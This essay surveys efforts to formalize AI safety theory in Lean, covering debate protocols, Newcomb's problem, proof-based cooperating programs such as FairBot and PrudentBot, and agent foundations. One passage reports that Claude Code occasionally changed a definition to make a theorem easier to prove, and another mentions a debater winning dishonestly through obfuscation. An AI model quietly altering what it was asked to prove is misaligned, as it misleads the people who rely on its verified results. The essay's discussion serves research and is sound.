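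Irving (2023) announced the result on the Lean forum in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calling it "a fairly simple theorem" and a fun exercise. In another thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, Irving explained how the code defined probability distributions but wasn't fully confident that this was the right choice. Eric Wieser reviewed the code and suggested many improvements. The collaboration was modest, but it focused on the definitions and design, where help was most useful.

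In *lunatic at large's shortform*, the blogger objects that the usual theory of debate covers only questions about the output of a fixed calculation. A physics simulation could test whether a submarine will be watertight at a depth of one kilometre, for example, but the answer depends on how finely the simulation divides up the submarine, and nobody knows in advance how fine is fine enough. The blogger suggests that each debater first name a level of detail beyond which its answer won't change. The judge would then use the finer of the two. This changes the definition of a debate, so it needs a new theorem.

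The protocol's inventors have also turned to a different one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a protocol designed to stop a dishonest debater from winning with an argument too complicated for its opponent to refute. The Lean proof about the older protocol is still correct but doesn't apply to the new one.

### Newcomb's problem

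The best-known dispute in decision theory, over Newcomb's problem, involves only a few lines of arithmetic. A player faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing, and can take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

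Evidential decision theory tells the player to treat each choice as evidence about what the predictor did. Someone who takes one box has a 99% chance of finding the million, and someone who takes both has a 1% chance. The average winnings are

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

This theory therefore recommends one box, and would do so for any predictor that was right more than 50.05% of the time.

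Under causal decision theory, the player considers only what the choice can cause. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and the player cannot change that now. If the player assigns probability p to the million being there, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more. This is true for every p, so under this theory the player should take both.

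In Lean, the two sides can even share their definitions:

```lean
def oneBox (p : ℚ) : ℚ := p * 1000000
def bothBoxes (p : ℚ) : ℚ := p * 1000000 + 1000

example : oneBox 0.99 > bothBoxes 0.01 := by
  norm_num [oneBox, bothBoxes]
example (p : ℚ) : bothBoxes p > oneBox p := by
  norm_num [oneBox, bothBoxes]
```

The first example is the evidential calculation and the second is the causal one. Both are theorems, and they don't contradict each other because an evidential theorist uses a different probability for each choice, while a causal theorist uses the same one for both. The code makes this difference easy to see, but the kernel has no rule for deciding which probabilities a rational player should use.

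Philosophers haven't settled it either. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) points out that prominent writers on each side have declared the other side wrong about Newcomb's problem without giving any formal reason. Anyone who chooses causal decision theory must also choose a version of it. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) notes that there are several, and uses the philosopher David Lewis's.

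*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) defends a third theory, in which an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and chooses the output that would have the best results. In Newcomb's problem, a good predictor has in effect calculated the same function, so the player should take one box. Functional decision theory disagrees with evidential theory in other cases. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Evidential theory seems to advise against smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Functional decision theory advises people who enjoy smoking to smoke, since it can't give them cancer.

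### Programs that cooperate by finding a proof

Other parts of the subject have clear definitions and surprising theorems. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so the standard prediction is that both will defect.

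Now suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy would make them defect. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but if both did this, they would simulate each other forever.

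*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

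Vladimir Slepnev showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This isn't obvious, because each will cooperate if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. The proof uses Löb's theorem: if arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, then it can prove S.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S is true". Suppose L is provable. Arithmetic can then prove that if L is provable, S is true. It can also prove that L is provable, so it can prove S. By the theorem's assumption, S is therefore true. This argument shows that if L is provable, then S is true, which is equivalent to L. Arithmetic can reproduce the whole argument, so it proves L and therefore S.

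To apply this to two FairBots, let A be the statement that the first cooperates and B the statement that the second does. The notation □A means "A is provable".

1. From the way the programs work, □A implies B, and □B implies A.
2. So if □A and □B are both true, then A and B are both true.
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can prove each part, so □(A and B) implies □A and □B.
4. Combining steps 2 and 3, □(A and B) implies "A and B".
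5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "A and B".

Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates. The argument still works if different people wrote the two programs in different languages. Real programs can't search forever, but Barasz and colleagues explain that a similar result holds for a limited search if the limit is high enough.

Lean users already have much of the logic needed to formalize this. The library *Foundation* contains Gödel's incompleteness theorems and material on provability logic, the system of rules for reasoning with □. Ecosyste.ms lists Shogo Saito and Mashu Noguchi as its authors, and FormalizedFormalLogic, the group that develops it, invites contributions. A separate master's thesis project, *Craig Interpolation for GL via Coalgebraic Proofs in Lean 4*, proves another theorem about provability logic.

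### Filling in the table of outcomes

FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so misses a chance to score 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot also requires a proof, from slightly stronger axioms, that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. Each row of this table gives one program's choices against the programs named at the top:

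| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| DefectBot | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| FairBot | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| PrudentBot | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |

A list of programs can be split into pairs in the same way as a list of equational laws. Four programs give 16 ordered pairs, and 4,694 programs would give about 22 million. Anyone could work on any pair without understanding the rest, which seems ideal for a large group of contributors.

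But a computer can fill in the whole table. The method covers what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents, which decide only by what they can prove about their opponents' behaviour. It works in levels. At level 0, every claim of the form "X is provable" counts as true. At each later level, such a claim counts as true only if X was true at all the earlier levels.

When FairBot plays DefectBot, the claim that DefectBot provably cooperates counts as true at level 0, so FairBot cooperates. But DefectBot defects at level 0, so from level 1 onwards the claim is false and FairBot defects. Two FairBots both cooperate at level 0, and therefore at every later level. The choices eventually stop changing, and the final ones go in the table. Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that used this kind of calculation to check their results.

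According to the Alignment Forum's page on *provability logic*, an algorithm can decide every question in this logic, although no algorithm can do this for all of arithmetic. The participants in the Equational Theories Project had no such algorithm for their laws.

People still have to think of new programs and decide what to ask about them. The first open problem that Barasz and colleagues list is to find a natural definition of the best modal agent. No program can do at least as well as every rival against every opponent, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Weaker definitions have other problems. The researchers want a nontrivial definition that some program satisfies. Volunteers can't start proving that a program is the best until someone defines "best".

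### Whether the field is ready

In *Formalising decision theory is hard*, Finnveden (2019) agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about the standard puzzles. Finnveden once assumed the rest was "just formalism", but came to see the formalism as a large unsolved part of the problem. Each rival theory is a cluster of formal versions, which may recommend different actions. The puzzles are also much simpler than situations real agents might face, which may involve more than two options and opponents that are neither copies of the agent nor perfect predictors.

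Another difficulty is that functional decision theory needs a meaning of "if" that ordinary logic does not provide, which researchers call a logical counterfactual. If a player is a program that, as a matter of mathematical fact, takes one box, the theory has to compare this with what would happen if the same program took both. In ordinary logic, a false assumption implies everything, so Lean would accept a proof that if the program took both boxes, the player would get $1,001,000, and also a proof that the player would get nothing. Finnveden says it is unclear whether a natural logical counterfactual exists.

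In the comments, Vanessa Kosoy called the whole approach confused because it separates making decisions from learning about the world. Kosoy argued that an ordinary learning algorithm that faces Newcomb's problem many times will end up taking one box because that choice pays better. Abram Demski agreed that a theory should include learning, but the two disagreed about which puzzles a good theory has to solve and whether good agents should always reach outcomes that they couldn't all improve on. Both said they were unsure what the requirements should be. A proof assistant could have checked their arguments once they had agreed on the requirements, but most of the discussion was about what those should be.

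Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, similarly says in *Agent foundations* (2025) that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study. An earlier post, *My research agenda in agent foundations*, sets out Altair's plan to define concepts formally and test the definitions on examples before proving theorems about them. One concept is optimization, roughly steering a system into a small set of states. The examples include humans, biological evolution, a ball rolling down a hill, and a cap that keeps water in a bottle. A definition broad enough to cover evolution may also cover the ball, and researchers have to decide whether it should.

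Altair doesn't expect experiments to help with this. One critic replied that researchers who don't test their definitions against people or existing AI systems could end up with elegant mathematics that applies to neither. Another reader pointed to Turing machines and information theory as ideas that came largely from thinking. The critic answered that scientists only know such ideas are useful because they later compared them with the world. Lean can't help researchers make that comparison.

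### The case for formalizing now

People can discover that a definition is faulty by trying to write it precisely and prove things about it. Garg's project, for example, found that a bound in a published paper appeared to be missing a factor of 2, and proved a corrected version. But this process doesn't automatically reveal faults, as Li's continuity condition shows.

A researcher can also hand a precise conjecture to other people or to an AI system. The blogger lunatic at large urged people who want AI to prove theorems about alignment to formalize their questions soon. They complained that Mathlib had almost no game theory, so even an AI that reasoned perfectly would have no framework for checking its proofs of the blogger's own research questions.

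Strangers have worked on such conjectures without a proof assistant. In *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, Nisan (2012) posted some definitions, results and a conjecture on the forum LessWrong. One reader correctly guessed that a definition treated cooperation and defection differently. Another declared the work wrong because one formula broke the rules of arithmetic's formal language, and Nisan replied that it was shorthand and supplied the full version. Readers also suggested ways to prove the conjecture, and Nisan eventually posted a proof in the comments. Lean would have prevented the argument over shorthand by requiring the full formula from the start.

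Many conjectures in the field aren't as precise as Nisan's. In the discussion of Finnveden's post, Kosoy proposed that in any "suitable" repeated game between players with limited memory, a certain kind of equilibrium would always be efficient. The statement didn't specify which games were suitable, and one of its conditions had a question mark after it. Kosoy or another expert would have to settle both points before anyone could offer the conjecture to strangers as a task.

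### A proposal that attracted no money

A proposal on the funding website Manifund would have tested some of these ideas. The applicant, a mathematician with some Lean experience, wanted to build a public collection of formalized results and conjectures from AI safety theory. Possible sources included Kosoy's research and the older ideas of logical induction and quantilizers. Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Quantilizers are agents that choose at random from their better options instead of always taking the best one.

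For each result, the applicant would write a short article containing only the definitions and statements, then translate it into Lean by hand. The Lean file would have "sorry" in place of most proofs, along with simple lemmas to test the definitions. AI systems would write the missing proofs, and Comparator would check that the proofs establish the original statements.

This reverses Garg's division of labour, in which AI writes the statements and people are supposed to review them. The applicant had seen Claude Code occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. People who write the statements themselves have to think about every definition, but they can easily put off reviewing statements written by AI, as Garg's unreviewed statements show.

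The proposal also included ideas for involving strangers if there was time. The applicant might offer bounties for proofs and use Comparator to decide which submissions to pay for. Another idea was to test how well people can spot deliberately misleading formal statements.

The applicant asked for at least $7,000, enough for two months, and at most $30,000, enough for six. The smaller budget was $3,500 a month, including $3,000 for salary and only $200 for AI. The proposal's page lists no bids, but that doesn't prove the plan was bad. Potential donors may not have seen it or may have preferred other projects.

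The applicant also gave a reason for doubt, acknowledging in the proposal that the field seems to be held back more by a lack of good definitions and conjectures than by a lack of proofs, and that researchers don't have a good mathematical definition of a "safe" AI system. The applicant still thought the work would develop useful skills, especially for checking whether future AI systems' proofs are correct.

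### What volunteers could work on

The factors that helped the Equational Theories Project apply very differently to proved theorems, precisely stated conjectures, and concepts nobody has managed to define.

| Factor | Finished theorems | Stated conjectures | Unsettled concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear goal and measurable progress | Yes | A clear goal, but progress is hard to measure | No |
| Separate tasks | Yes, once someone has written a blueprint | Between conjectures, but not always within one | Few: a new definition can change everyone's work |
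| Easy for newcomers | Yes, with some Lean or an AI agent | Sometimes | Only for suggesting examples |
| Easy and hard tasks, with useful partial results | Yes | Yes, if special cases are useful | Partly: a counterexample can rule out a definition |
| Shared forum, code and standards | Code, but in separate libraries | Mostly forums | Forums only |
| Tools for viewing progress | Yes | People could adapt existing ones | Hard to design |
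| Existing software that does much of the work | Yes | For proofs | Only for testing consequences |
| Openness to new methods | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Formalizing finished theorems is the easiest work to organize, but a crowd is least necessary there. Li, Zhang and Garg each led a formalization alone, and AI agents can now write long proofs. Volunteers who know the subject and can read Lean would be more useful, because they could review statements like the 193 in Garg's finished papers that nobody had checked.

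Strangers could contribute more to resolving stated conjectures, because nobody knows in advance which method will work. Bounties would suit this work. The main obstacle is that experts first have to produce enough precise conjectures. The Equational Theories Project got 22 million questions from one short definition, whereas a single question in agent foundations may take months to state. A list of modal agents would also generate millions of questions, but an algorithm can answer those.

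Volunteers can look for flaws in proposed definitions of unsettled concepts, as they can with software specifications. They could submit a Lean proof that no agent satisfies a definition, that every agent does, or that it gives an absurd answer in a simple case. For instance, someone could prove that a ball rolling down a hill is an optimizer under a new definition of optimization. Altair and other researchers would then have to decide whether to change the definition or accept the result.
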